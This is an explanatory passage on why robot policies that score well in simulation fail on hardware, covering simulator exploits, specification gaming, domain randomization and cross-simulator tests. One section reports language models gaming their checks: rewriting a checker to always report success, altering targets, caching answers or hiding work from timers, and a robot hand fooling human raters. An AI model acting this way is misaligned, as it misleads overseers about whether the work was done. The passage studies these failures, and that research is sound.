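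The timing of a failure on hardware can also help identify its cause. A fragile gait should follow its simulated path for the first few steps and then drift away, whereas a robot that depends on a push that exists only in simulation should fall behind from the start. The disparity measure for the quadruped loses this information when it is summed over time.

A policy can also do poorly because the test world is too difficult, so a policy known to work is a useful control. In Singh's physics model, the walking policy released by the original system's developers fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. The three policies that fell every time had earned total rewards of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 inside their own neural simulators. A policy that was trained in the developers' simulator and fell in 10 percent of its episodes had earned 2.07. These rewards come from different simulators, so their sizes are not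 strictly comparable.

Singh also measured how far the policies' simulated states and commands were from the recordings used to train the simulators. For the policies that failed, this distance was 6.6 to 7.9 times that of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy that mostly stayed up. Singh concludes that training led the policies into regions where the networks' errors raised their rewards. The high rewards and the distance from the data both fit that conclusion, but Singh did not test it directly by correcting the errors in those regions and scoring the same policies again.

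## Hide-and-seek agents that broke the physics, and how this relates to specification gaming

Lupu and colleagues suspected the Open Ant's contact code because they had seen the robot's feet jitter. People often notice exploits this way, by watching a policy run in the simulator it was trained in, which seems to contradict the claim that a test in that simulator cannot expose them. The best-known exploit noticed this way comes from a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*.

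The game took place in MuJoCo, in an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers. A round lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, the hiders earned −1 at each step if a seeker could see any of them and +1 otherwise. The seekers earned the opposite. The boxes and ramps did not count toward the score. Each agent was a sphere that could push itself along the floor, turn, grab a nearby object, and lock an object so that the other team could not move it.

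The two teams trained against each other. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that they went through six stages.

| Rounds played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers climb over the fort walls on ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
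| 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the forts |
| 458 million | Hiders lock every box before building |

### Surfing on boxes and pushing ramps through walls

In the fifth stage, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and "surf" it to the hiders' fort. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last.

A person standing on a crate cannot do this by pushing steadily on it. The crate pushes back equally hard, the two forces cancel, and only the floor could set the pair in motion. In the simulator, the move action applied a force directly to the agent, whether or not it was touching the ground. With m for the seeker's mass, M for the box's and v for their shared speed, the two cases are

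$$\text{real: }(m+M)\frac{dv}{dt}=F_{\text{floor}},\qquad \text{simulated: }(m+M)\frac{dv}{dt}=F_{\text{floor}}+F_{\text{move}}.$$

The grab action tied the seeker to the box, so the movement force F_move carried both along. MuJoCo computed the motion correctly for the forces it received. The error was in the environment's design, which let agents propel themselves with nothing to push against. This shortcut is harmless on the floor, where the force stands in for legs or wheels. It becomes an error only when an agent leaves the floor, and the seekers took 380 million rounds to find a way of doing that that increased their reward.

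The hiders' trick involved the physics engine. OpenAI describes hiders pushing a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories, quotes this description. Soft contacts are a likely explanation. An object pressed against a soft wall sinks in until the wall's resistance balances the push. If it sinks past the middle, the shortest way out is on the far side, and the contact code may then push it out through that side.

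An older collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), traces a related contact fault in more detail. A simulator of soft robots saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. An evolutionary search responded with robots of only a few cells. Between one step and the next, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision, and the program then pushed them out. A cell falling at speed v can sink by up to vh during a time step of length h. If the ground acts like a spring of stiffness k, the push returns up to

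$$\tfrac12 k\,(vh)^2$$

of energy that the robot never spent. A time step ten times as long therefore allows a hundred times as much free energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor, much like the imaginary humanoid that glides on its feet.

### What the score recorded

Seekers earned the same +1 per step whether they surfed into a fort or climbed in over a ramp, as did hiders whether they pushed the ramps out of the arena or locked them. Other statistics were hardly more informative. Box movement during the main part of the game rose only slightly when surfing began. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all.

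Baker and colleagues call reward an insufficient metric for games like hide-and-seek, though for a different reason: when both sides improve together, their scores may not change. They discovered the tricks by looking at what the agents did.

People who saw the same footage interpreted box surfing differently. The Quanta article treats it as inventive tool use in a setting with real-world rules, and reports that the simulator prevented impossible actions such as walking through walls. Baker and colleagues count surfing as the fifth stage of progress, but their closing discussion lists it among the "small inaccuracies" that agents exploited. Both readings are reasonable because nobody planned to build these agents as physical robots, for which surfing would count as an exploit.

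### What a person watching adds

A video of a rollout shows which part of the simulator the score depends on, and the viewer may already know how the real world behaves in that respect. The video itself contains no more information about the real floor than the score does, since both come from the same computation.

An engineer who knows only that a policy has a high walking score might give it an 80 percent chance of working on the robot, allowing for all the ways the simulator could be wrong. If the engineer then watches the rollout and sees the humanoid glide forward on vibrating feet, the estimate might drop to perhaps 5 percent, because real robots whose feet shake generally stay in place. The drop comes from the engineer's experience of real robots, since a viewer who knew only this simulator would find gliding as normal as walking.

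People can spot exploits inside the training simulator, but they do it with outside knowledge that nobody wrote into the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives several examples from other sciences. In one, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists' energy model allowed this, but they knew it was impossible. After they corrected the model, the next search broke another physical law. In an example from geophysics, a search for underground rock layouts that would explain recorded echoes reached very high scores, but an expert rejected the layouts as piles of rock that no one with experience of seismic data could accept.

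Viewers also raise false alarms. Dharna and colleagues retell how a learned controller for the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor stabilized the plasma with coils meant for another purpose. The method surprised the physicists, but it worked on the actual machine. The physicists asked the team not to use it again because it strained the equipment. If they had judged it from a simulation alone, they might have dismissed a method that worked.

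A viewer can watch only a sample of rollouts. If an exploit appears in 1 percent of them, the chance of missing it in 100 viewings is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Missing it matters little when the score is a success rate, because such an exploit can add at most 1 percentage point. Describing complicated behavior is a harder problem. Baker and colleagues expect that judging progress by observation "will become intractable" as environments grow, and they propose separate tests of particular abilities. But their tests use the same types of objects and the same actions as the game, so they measure skill within the simulated world.

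### Scores above a physical limit

A score that exceeds a known physical limit is a warning for the same reason an impossible movement on screen is. On a level floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a robot that moves by pushing against the floor cannot accelerate faster than 0.8 times gravity, or 7.8 meters per second squared, so it can cover at most 3.9 meters in the first second from rest. If the recorded distance is 6 meters, something is wrong, and no one has to watch the rollout to know it. The friction coefficient must come from a real floor, because a limit computed from the simulator's own friction setting would inherit any error in that setting.

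Energy provides another check, because a robot's mechanical energy cannot rise by more than its motors supply. The simulated swimmers that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s would have failed it. They twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water. The cause was the simple Euler method, which computes each new position and speed from the current ones. For a part that swings like a weight on a spring at frequency f, the method in its basic form multiplies the energy at every time step h by

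$$1+(2\pi f h)^2.$$

With a time step of one millisecond, the energy of a part that swings once per second grows by 4 percent each second. At ten swings per second, it grows about 51-fold in the same time. The simulator was therefore adequate for ordinary movement but badly wrong for rapid twitching.

Programmers also treat an implausibly high score as a warning. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) had AI agents speed up programs for graphics chips, and some reported speedups exceeded 1,000-fold because the programs were returning stored answers from an earlier run. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 generated programs moved their work to a part of the chip that the timer did not cover, for an apparent overall speedup of 18-fold. An 18-fold speedup is suspicious but possible, so the score alone could not show whether it was real. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), 14.5 percent of submitted programs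 failed the checks for cheating. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required, which does not necessarily produce an implausible speed.

The gliding humanoid would pass a speed check too. It moves at exactly the commanded speed, and a real humanoid could walk that fast.

### Exploits that look normal on screen

Some exploits don't involve strange movement. For instance, the navigation agents that slid along walls appeared to drive smoothly, as characters do in many video games.

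Forces are harder still to judge by eye. Suppose a two-fingered gripper lifts a half-kilogram glass, which weighs 4.9 newtons. Friction at the two fingertips has to carry that weight, so each finger must press with at least

$$N=\frac{mg}{2\mu}.$$

If the simulated friction coefficient μ is 0.5, a squeeze of 4.9 newtons is enough to lift the glass. If the real coefficient is 0.25, the gripper needs 9.8 newtons. A policy that loses points for effort will learn the lighter squeeze, so the lift looks perfect on screen but the glass slips on the real robot. Policies that depend on motors without delay, or on sensor readings more exact than any real sensor gives, also work in simulation and fail on the robot. A viewer could find these faults only by comparing the simulated numbers with measurements from the hardware.

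Training can also produce behavior that misleads the viewer. In a 2017 experiment, people judged from video clips whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object, and their judgments served as the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers then added visual cues to make depth easier to judge. A viewer's opinion is a useful check because training has not selected for it, but using that opinion as the reward favors any behavior the viewer wrongly accepts.

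Exploits of this kind can also occur in physical equipment. Dharna and colleagues describe an evolutionary search that built circuits on a real board to produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal. The winning circuit had a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The researchers found that the circuit was a radio receiver amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals were stable enough to score well over the scoring program's two-millisecond sample. Repeating the same measurement in the same room would probably have confirmed the score.

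### A flawed reward or a flawed world

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its main example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

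Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, so simulator exploits count as specification gaming. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. They call the underlying problem "a failure of abstraction" because the designers assumed something false about the simulated physics, perhaps without ever thinking about it. They warn that designers can make similar false assumptions about real systems, such as assuming when they build traffic software that the road network's computers have no security holes.

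Dharna and colleagues divide these cases into two kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, so the agent can follow the rules and still collect points that don't reflect the goal. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment has bugs or missing constraints. They call the boundary "fuzzy" because the reward and the environment define the task together.

In robotics, different tests expose the two kinds of flaw. A real arm can flip a block and raise its bottom face just as high as in simulation. If the hardware test uses the same scoring rule, the real and simulated scores will match, so the value gap is zero and the test misses the flaw. Anyone who knows the goal can see this problem by watching the simulation. The robot with hooked legs scores far lower on a real floor under the same scoring rule, so a hardware test exposes its exploit. Someone watching the simulation would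 notice it only if they knew how legs and floors behave.

### When the repair decides the label

Two cases from a benchmark based on the video game *StarCraft II*, in which separate learned policies control the soldiers of a small army, show how unclear the boundary can be. In the first case, the agents earned points for damaging enemies, including damage to shields that grow back. They learned to wear down an enemy's shield, let it recover and wear it down again, without killing the enemy. If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it before the shield recovers earns 150 points, but each time the shield fully recovers, the agents can earn another 50. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flawed reward.

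In the second case, there were no extra points for damage, and the rewards rose as if the agents were learning to fight. The researchers looked at the behavior and saw the agents running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside that area, the game's built-in computer player took over and fought competently for them. The benchmark's developers changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over, so Dharna and colleagues class the case as a flawed environment. They add that it would have counted as a flawed reward if the developers had instead deducted points whenever the built-in player took over.

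The agents' behavior is the same under either label, so the label describes how the engineers chose to repair the problem. The possible repairs have different effects, as the Open Ant shows. Lupu and colleagues changed the softness and damping of the simulated contacts. They could instead have deducted points for rapid motor commands, much as Seo and colleagues' walking reward did for jerky ones. A deduction discourages one way of exploiting the error but leaves the error in place, so a slower movement might still exploit it. It may also discourage rapid movements that work on the real robot. But a deduction takes one line of code, while correcting the physics requires knowing how real contacts behave.

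### Goodhart's law

Dharna and colleagues connect flawed rewards with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once someone tries to maximize it. Their example is *NetHack*, a dungeon game whose real goal is so hard to reach that researchers train agents on the game's points instead. In a 2021 contest, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points rather than progressing toward the goal.

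Goodhart's law also applies to simulated scores, because training optimizes them as a stand-in for real scores. Taken literally, though, the law is too strong for ordinary modeling errors. In the earlier example of choosing among gaits, a larger search made the winner's simulated score a worse forecast of its real score but still found a better gait, except when the rare bug was present. The law covers both outcomes but doesn't predict which will occur, because that depends on how large the largest errors are and whether the search can reach them.

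Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger training algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. This happened in a *NetHack* task that required finding a character called the Oracle. A new method succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, where earlier ones had often failed. Its agent stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which made monsters take on random appearances. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted the task as complete. The loophole was already there when earlier methods were tested, so the fact that earlier policies did not exploit a simulator is weak evidence that the next one will not.

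### Is it gaming if the reward is right?

The seekers were rewarded for finding the hiders, which was the goal of the game. Likewise, an engineer who wants a robot to walk forward and rewards forward distance is rewarding the right quantity. Whether exploiting the physics then counts as specification gaming depends partly on the definition. Krakovna and colleagues count it because they treat the environment as part of the specification. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) instead lists reward gaming separately from robustness problems. Under a division like this, a policy with a correct reward that fails because the real world differs from its training world would have a robustness problem.

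The broader definition fits simulator exploits better. The engineer wants the physical robot to cover distance, while the program rewards distance covered by a simulated one. Both distances are calculated with the same formula, but they differ wherever the simulator is wrong. A policy that glides on vibrating feet meets the program's specification without doing what the engineer wants. A fragile gait, which may never have benefited from a simulator error, is better described as a robustness problem. However, the broader term can mislead about the remedy because it suggests rewriting the reward, and no formula for forward distance will make simulated feet grip like real ones.

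### Language models that pass their own tests

Language models trained on test results can produce a similar false success. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The models could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the program that checked the answer. The training reward depended on whether the check passed. The researchers separately compared each answer with the original puzzle but did not use that result in training.

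Two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. In a later test, models were first trained on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, roughly 1.2 percent of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, one of these models passed the check without solving the puzzle in 96.3 percent of cases, by replacing the checking program with one that always reported success. A smaller model trained without the examples cheated in 60.7 percent of cases, by changing the target to a number it could reach. Another model, similar in size to the one that cheated most, almost never cheated even after training on the examples.

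Testing the model on new puzzles with the same editable files would not have exposed the cheating, just as testing a robot policy on new floors does not expose its exploitation of the contact code. The parallel is weaker in other respects. The puzzle files involve no modeling error, since arithmetic is the same in training and in use. The model also changed the test itself, whereas a robot policy can normally affect its score only by moving simulated objects. The *Doom* agent that steered its world model's hidden state is closer to the puzzle case.

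Independent checks are also far quicker for software. Khalifa and colleagues needed only to evaluate a sum. *X-Coder* (2026) reports signs of cheating in 60 of 700 inspected attempts at programming problems. Most of these copied the sample answers into the program, and 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test. A hidden test for a program takes moments to run, while Kadian and colleagues' robot trials took more than 40 hours.

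## Randomized simulators tested on new parameter values

New random seeds and new floor plans leave a simulator's physics unchanged, but engineers can vary the physics too. In *domain randomization*, they train a policy across many versions of a simulator that differ in masses, frictions, delays and other parameters. They can then test the policy on versions it did not train in. A policy that does well on these new versions cannot depend on one wrong parameter value. This is the strongest argument for trusting a policy's score in its own training simulator.

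The gripper that learned to lift a glass with only 4.9 newtons per finger dropped the real glass because its simulator always used a friction coefficient of 0.5, twice the real value. If the simulated coefficient instead varies evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 across rollouts, a squeeze of 4.9 newtons fails in half of them, and only a squeeze of at least 12.3 newtons succeeds in all of them. A policy that learns this firmer squeeze also lifts the real glass, even though nobody has measured the real coefficient.

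In symbols, let J(π, ξ) be the score of policy π in the version with parameters ξ. If some version ξ* behaves exactly like the real world, then

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=J(\pi,\xi^*)\;\ge\;\min_{\xi}J(\pi,\xi).$$

A policy that succeeds in every version therefore succeeds on the robot. An engineer cannot test every version, but if the policy succeeds in 300 newly drawn ones, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that it fails in at most 1 percent of the family. A policy that failed in 1 percent of versions would pass all 300 tests with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

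In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) treat the simulator as a set of models with adjustable physical parameters. They compare the real-world score of a policy trained across the set with the best possible real-world score, and prove that under mild conditions such training can succeed without any real-world data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that engineers train over a broad range of simulators so that the real world falls within that range.

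The ranges of randomized parameters can be wide. To train a humanoid controller, *M3imic* (2026) varied ground friction from 0.1, about that of ice, to 1.6, more than that of rubber on dry concrete. It also varied the robot's mass and joint damping, pushed the robot at up to half a meter per second, and added noise to its sensors.

### Randomizing whatever the robot should ignore

Roboticists used the idea before it had this name. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, observed that a simulator has to be accurate only in the features the finished controller relies on. Everything else is filler that the program needs to run. Jakobi advised varying the filler at random from trial to trial, so that no controller can score reliably by depending on it. He also advised varying the accurately modeled parts slightly, so that controllers learn to tolerate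 small errors in them.

The variation has to occur between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues added more noise than the real robot experiences, but they added it to every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the noise and failed on the real robot.

The new method's first test used a robot less than 6 centimeters across. It drove up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a light on one side, and had to turn toward that side at the junction. Instead of modeling the junction, the simulation moved the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another, which put a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall useless by setting them high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. On the real robot, an evolved controller turned the correct way in all 60 trials, including 20 in a corridor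 11 centimeters wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

In the second test, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while lamps overhead flashed at different frequencies. Jakobi modeled the shapes as brighter than the walls and randomized how the brightness changed. The controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials. Controllers evolved on the physical equipment under steady light had failed completely once the lamps started flashing.

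Jakobi's argument requires that the varied instances of a filler feature have nothing in common that a controller could use. Jakobi admits that this may be very difficult to ensure, and that such features can be "subtle and hard to spot". Programmers can randomize only the features they have recognized as filler.

In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi simulated an eight-legged robot without randomly varying the physics. The simulation matched reality only when the robot walked properly. For example, a leg in the air still moved the simulated robot a little, which no real leg does. This effect shrank as the leg rose, so the gaits that scored best lifted each returning leg high. The scoring code also deducted points for dragging the belly. The evolved controllers walked on the real robot, though Jakobi reports no measurements. The method worked because Jakobi knew what good walking looks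 like and designed the scoring so that exploiting the unrealistic physics did not raise the score.

### A robot hand trained on varied physics

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested orientations. For each simulated rollout, they varied friction (0.7 to 1.3 times the standard value), masses (0.5 to 1.5 times) and joint damping (0.3 to 3 times), among other parameters. They also added effects missing from their basic simulator, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions and position markers that briefly vanish. To learn what each addition contributed, they trained separate policies without it and gave each policy 10 trials on the physical hand. They scored each trial by the number of consecutive successful rotations, up to 50.

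| Training simulators | Median rotations on the real hand | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All variations | 13 | 18.8 |
| Without sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Without varied physics parameters | 2 | 3.5 |
| Without the added effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| None of these | 0 | 1.1 |

Single trials of the best policy ranged from 1 to 50 rotations, so the median of 10 trials is only a rough estimate, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large to be due to chance. Training with the variations took about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the same simulated performance that training without them reached in about 3 years.

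Memory also mattered. A policy with memory of earlier moments in the rollout reached a median of 13 on the real hand, while one without memory reached 3.5. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory contents could be used to tell in 80 percent of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The policy could therefore adjust to the version of the simulator it was in instead of using one compromise for all versions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) had also found that policies with memory cope with more variation, and Chen and colleagues also stress memory in their theory.

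Leaving out the added effects hurt the policy as much as not varying the parameters. Varying masses and frictions evidently could not make up for delays and motor slack missing from the simulator.

The hand experiment is better evidence for randomization as a training method than as a test. In 100 simulated trials, the policy averaged 43.4 rotations, with a median of 50, but on the real hand it achieved less than half that average. Some failures had causes missing from the simulator. For example, the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole in the hand. With a ball, the researchers never got more than a few rotations in a row. They suspect the cause was either rolling parameters they had not varied or small imperfections in the hand, such as the screw holes.

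### How SPOTA decides when to stop

Training on too few versions lets a policy fit those versions in particular. Muratore and colleagues designed SPOTA to detect this and to continue until the problem is small. The quantity it estimates is the optimality gap, the amount by which a policy with weights θ falls short of the best average score that any policy could reach over the whole family of simulators:

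$$G(\theta)=\max_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta',\xi)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a few simulators, five in the first round, and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw fresh simulators and train a reference policy on those alone, starting from the candidate's weights. Do this 20 times with new draws.
3. Run the candidate in the simulators that each reference policy trained on, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and subtract its score from the reference policy's.
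4. Where the candidate wins, look for another reference policy that beats it in that simulator. If there is none, count the difference as zero.
5. Average the differences. Then resample them 1,000 times to find an upper limit on the gap with about 95 percent confidence.
6. Stop if the limit is no higher than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, return to the first step with more simulators.

Suppose half of the reference policies beat the candidate by 100 points and the other half by 20, for an average difference of 60. If the threshold is 50, training continues, because a policy fitted to other sampled parameter values can still do noticeably better.

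The comparison favors the reference policies because each is tested on the same simulators it trained on. This selection effect raises their scores, so the estimated gap is on average at least as large as the true one. This safeguard depends on the training algorithm. If the algorithm gets stuck and can't improve on the candidate's weights, every difference comes out near zero, even for a poor candidate. Muratore and colleagues call this dependence the method's most notable limitation. The check also takes a lot of compute, since each round trains 21 policies, only one of which can go on the robot.

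### Two balancing machines

Muratore and colleagues tried SPOTA on two laboratory machines. The ball-balancer tilts a plate to center a ball on it, and the cart-pole drives a cart to keep a pole upright. For the ball-balancer, they varied 21 parameters, including the ball's mass, the efficiency of the motors and a delay of up to 60 milliseconds.

They compared SPOTA with EPOpt and with ordinary training. EPOpt also trains on varied simulators but concentrates on those where the policy does worst, while ordinary training used one simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values. In simulation, they changed one parameter at a time and ran 360 rollouts at each setting. The policies from ordinary training did worse as the ball's mass, the friction or the delay moved away from the standard value. The SPOTA and EPOpt policies performed well over a wider range. Testing at new parameter values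 thus exposed a weakness that a test at the standard values would have missed.

The hardware trials showed the same pattern. Each policy had 40 trials on the ball-balancer and 10 on the cart-pole. The policies from ordinary training failed in all but two trials on the ball-balancer and in every trial on the cart-pole, although they had solved both tasks in their own simulator. Policies trained with randomization succeeded in most cases. For these machines, a policy's sensitivity to new parameter values was a useful warning that it would fail on the hardware.

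On the cart-pole, however, every policy lost more of its simulated performance than on the ball-balancer. Muratore and colleagues blame effects missing from their model where a small, badly worn plastic gear on the cart meets the toothed rail. Their simulators varied the gear's radius, and no policy was sensitive to it, but changing the radius does not reproduce the effects of wear.

SPOTA's final upper limits did not reflect this difference. They were 46 points for the ball-balancer and 55 for the cart-pole, each a little over 2 percent of the highest undiscounted reward available in a training rollout. Each limit is calculated by comparing simulated scores, all of which came from simulators with an unworn gear.

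### Errors that every version shares

The value gap of a policy trained on n simulators has two parts. If Ĵₙ is its average score on those n and J̄ its average over the whole family, then

$$\hat J_n(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\big[\hat J_n(\pi)-\bar J(\pi)\big]+\big[\bar J(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big].$$

Scores on new draws estimate J̄, so they measure the first bracket, the overfitting to particular parameter values. The second bracket contains the real score, which no number of draws can reveal. A wide enough range of parameters includes a setting that corrects a parameter error, such as a wrong friction coefficient, but a structural error is present at every setting.

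The humanoid that glides on vibrating feet can illustrate a faulty contact rule. Suppose the robot weighs 30 kilograms, so that its feet press on the floor with 294 newtons on average. On a real floor, they press equally hard on the backward and forward strokes. The simulator's contact code wrongly gives 309 newtons on the backward stroke and 279 on the forward one. If each stroke lasts 0.025 seconds and the friction coefficient is μ, every cycle changes the simulated robot's speed by

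$$\Delta v=\frac{\mu\,(309-279)\times 0.025}{30}=0.025\,\mu\ \text{meters per second}.$$

That is 0.005 meters per second per cycle when μ is 0.2 and 0.02 when μ is 0.8. The robot moves forward in either case, and the policy can reach the commanded speed by vibrating for more or fewer cycles. It would therefore succeed in every trial of a simulator test with 10,000 new friction coefficients. On the real floor, the difference between the two forces is zero, so the robot stays in place whatever μ is.

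An integration method can cause the same problem. Muratore and colleagues used a time step of 0.002 seconds in all their simulators. Suppose a family of simulators with that time step also used the simple Euler method, which let Karl Sims's swimmers shoot through the water by twitching. The energy of a limb that swings once per second would then grow by 8 percent each second, and at five swings per second it would grow about sevenfold. Varying the masses, spring stiffnesses or time step would change how fast the energy grows, but it would still grow in every version. A policy that gains energy by shaking a limb would therefore pass in every version. Running the policy in a program with another integration method could expose the error.

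Randomization can sometimes compensate for a structural error, if some parameter setting has nearly the same effect. For example, the gripper's simulator does not model a film of water on the glass, but a low friction coefficient may imitate it well enough. Similarly, Andrychowicz and colleagues applied small random forces to the block to stand in for physics they had not modeled. Someone has to test such a substitute on the real object to find out whether it is good enough.

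### A six-legged robot that fell forward

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a structural error that arose in ordinary engineering work at Lenovo. The team trained a policy for a 32-kilogram, six-legged robot with the usual randomization, then ran it on the hardware. The robot could walk backward, but it fell when walking forward.

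The researchers traced the fault to the joints. A simplified form of their joint model is

$$I\ddot\theta+B\dot\theta=\tau-b\,\operatorname{sign}(\dot\theta),$$

where θ is the joint angle, I the inertia, τ the motor's torque, B the viscous friction and b the static friction. The usual randomization varies I, B and the strength of the motor but leaves out the last term. Viscous friction is proportional to speed, so it vanishes as the joint comes to rest. With b missing, even the slightest torque starts the joint moving, whatever the value of B. A real joint stays put until the torque exceeds b.

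Omitting static friction does little harm on most robots. In the lower-leg motor of the Go1, a widely used four-legged robot, static friction was only 0.13 percent of the maximum torque. In the six-legged robot's motor, it was 0.98 percent, about 0.44 newton-meters, largely because of waterproof seals. Removing the seals reduced the friction by 70 percent.

Hu and colleagues kept the seals and added the missing static friction term to the simulator. When they set it to the measured value, the simulated robot stood still and learned nothing. When they varied it between zero and 1.2 times the measured value, training worked, and the real robot walked steadily and climbed stairs. Randomization thus handled static friction well once the equations included it.

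The researchers report only whether the robot could walk, without a success rate, but the successful repair supports their diagnosis. The original policy had never needed to free a sticking joint, and it probably did not exploit the missing friction. New draws of the original parameters could not have revealed this problem because the joints moved freely in every version of the simulator. The same policy even did best of the three that the researchers tried in a second simulator.

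### What randomized training still misses

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that heavy randomization has gone out of use because it makes policies too cautious. The gripper's policy has this problem. It squeezes every glass with 12.3 newtons when 9.8 would lift the real one, and a thin glass might break. Morgenstein and colleagues say that teams now prefer to measure the robot's parameters carefully and calibrate one simulator to match. They report that policies trained in such a simulator of Apollo, a large humanoid, transfer reliably to the hardware without further training. Their claim about general practice is too broad, because *M3imic*, from the same month, uses wide randomization ranges. The reliability they describe comes from measurements of the robot, and they warn that parameter values calibrated for one simulator may not carry over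 to another.

Even a very small mismatch between simulation and reality can matter if a task has a strict safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulator can be arbitrarily close to reality, yet randomized training always produces an unsafe policy. The policy chooses the action with the higher reward, but that action's expected cost is within the permitted budget in simulation and slightly above it in the real world. A policy can therefore violate the safety limit even when the value gap is tiny.

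The survey *Physical AI* (October 2026) concludes that a narrow range of parameters can miss real conditions, an overly broad one wastes the policy's capacity, and neither covers contact effects missing from the model. Newer methods adjust the ranges automatically during training, but only for the parameters that engineers have chosen to vary. The survey therefore calls for direct real-world tests, with separate figures for errors in what the robot senses, how its body and surroundings move, and how its motors respond.

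## Testing in a second simulator

A simulator written by other people may not share the training simulator's structural errors. Many teams therefore train a policy in one physics engine and test it in another before they try it on a robot. For legged robots, teams often train in one of Nvidia's Isaac simulators, which can simulate thousands of robots at once on a graphics card, and test in MuJoCo, which is slower.

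Isaac Lab and MuJoCo handle contact differently. Zhou and colleagues explain that when simulated bodies overlap, Isaac Lab's physics engine pushes them apart within one physics step, up to a speed limit, while MuJoCo removes the overlap over several steps. A humanoid that glides on vibrating feet because of one engine's contact code might stay in place in the other.

If a result changes between engines, at least one of them simulates it inaccurately, but the change does not show which. *PhySA* (2026) presents a training method that reduced a simulated humanoid's joint accelerations by a factor of 2.47 in MuJoCo. In Isaac, the method made no measurable difference to smoothness, even with 50 to 60 times the weight on the smoothness reward. The paper attributes the difference mainly to how the two engines compute motion from one step to the next, which does not establish which engine is closer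 to a physical humanoid.

### Soccer kicks for a small humanoid

Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, compared results from two simulators with results on a robot. The robot was the Nao, a 58-centimeter humanoid often used in robot soccer. An evolutionary search looked for kicks in the simulator V-REP. Each candidate kick consisted of four poses for 24 joints and the time to spend on each. Once the ball moved forward, the score was

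$$f=100\,t\,(1+d),$$

where d is the distance the ball traveled and t is the time the robot stayed upright, up to 5 seconds.

The search found effective kicks in all three runs, but Eaton had noticed that many kicks evolved in V-REP failed on the robot. The second simulator, Webots, used a different physics engine and a slightly different model of the Nao. The difference in models mattered because V-REP's model misplaced the center of mass of some body parts.

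Eaton then picked ten kicks from one run, all with V-REP scores of around 3,000, and tried them in Webots and on the robot.

| Result in Webots | Kicks | Stable on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 |
| Unstable in some tests | 3 | 0 |
| Unstable in every test | 2 | 0 |

The V-REP scores were nearly equal, so they could not separate the good kicks from the bad ones. All four kicks that were stable on the robot were also stable in Webots, compared with one of the other six, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. A stable result in Webots raised the chance of a stable real kick from 40 to 80 percent.

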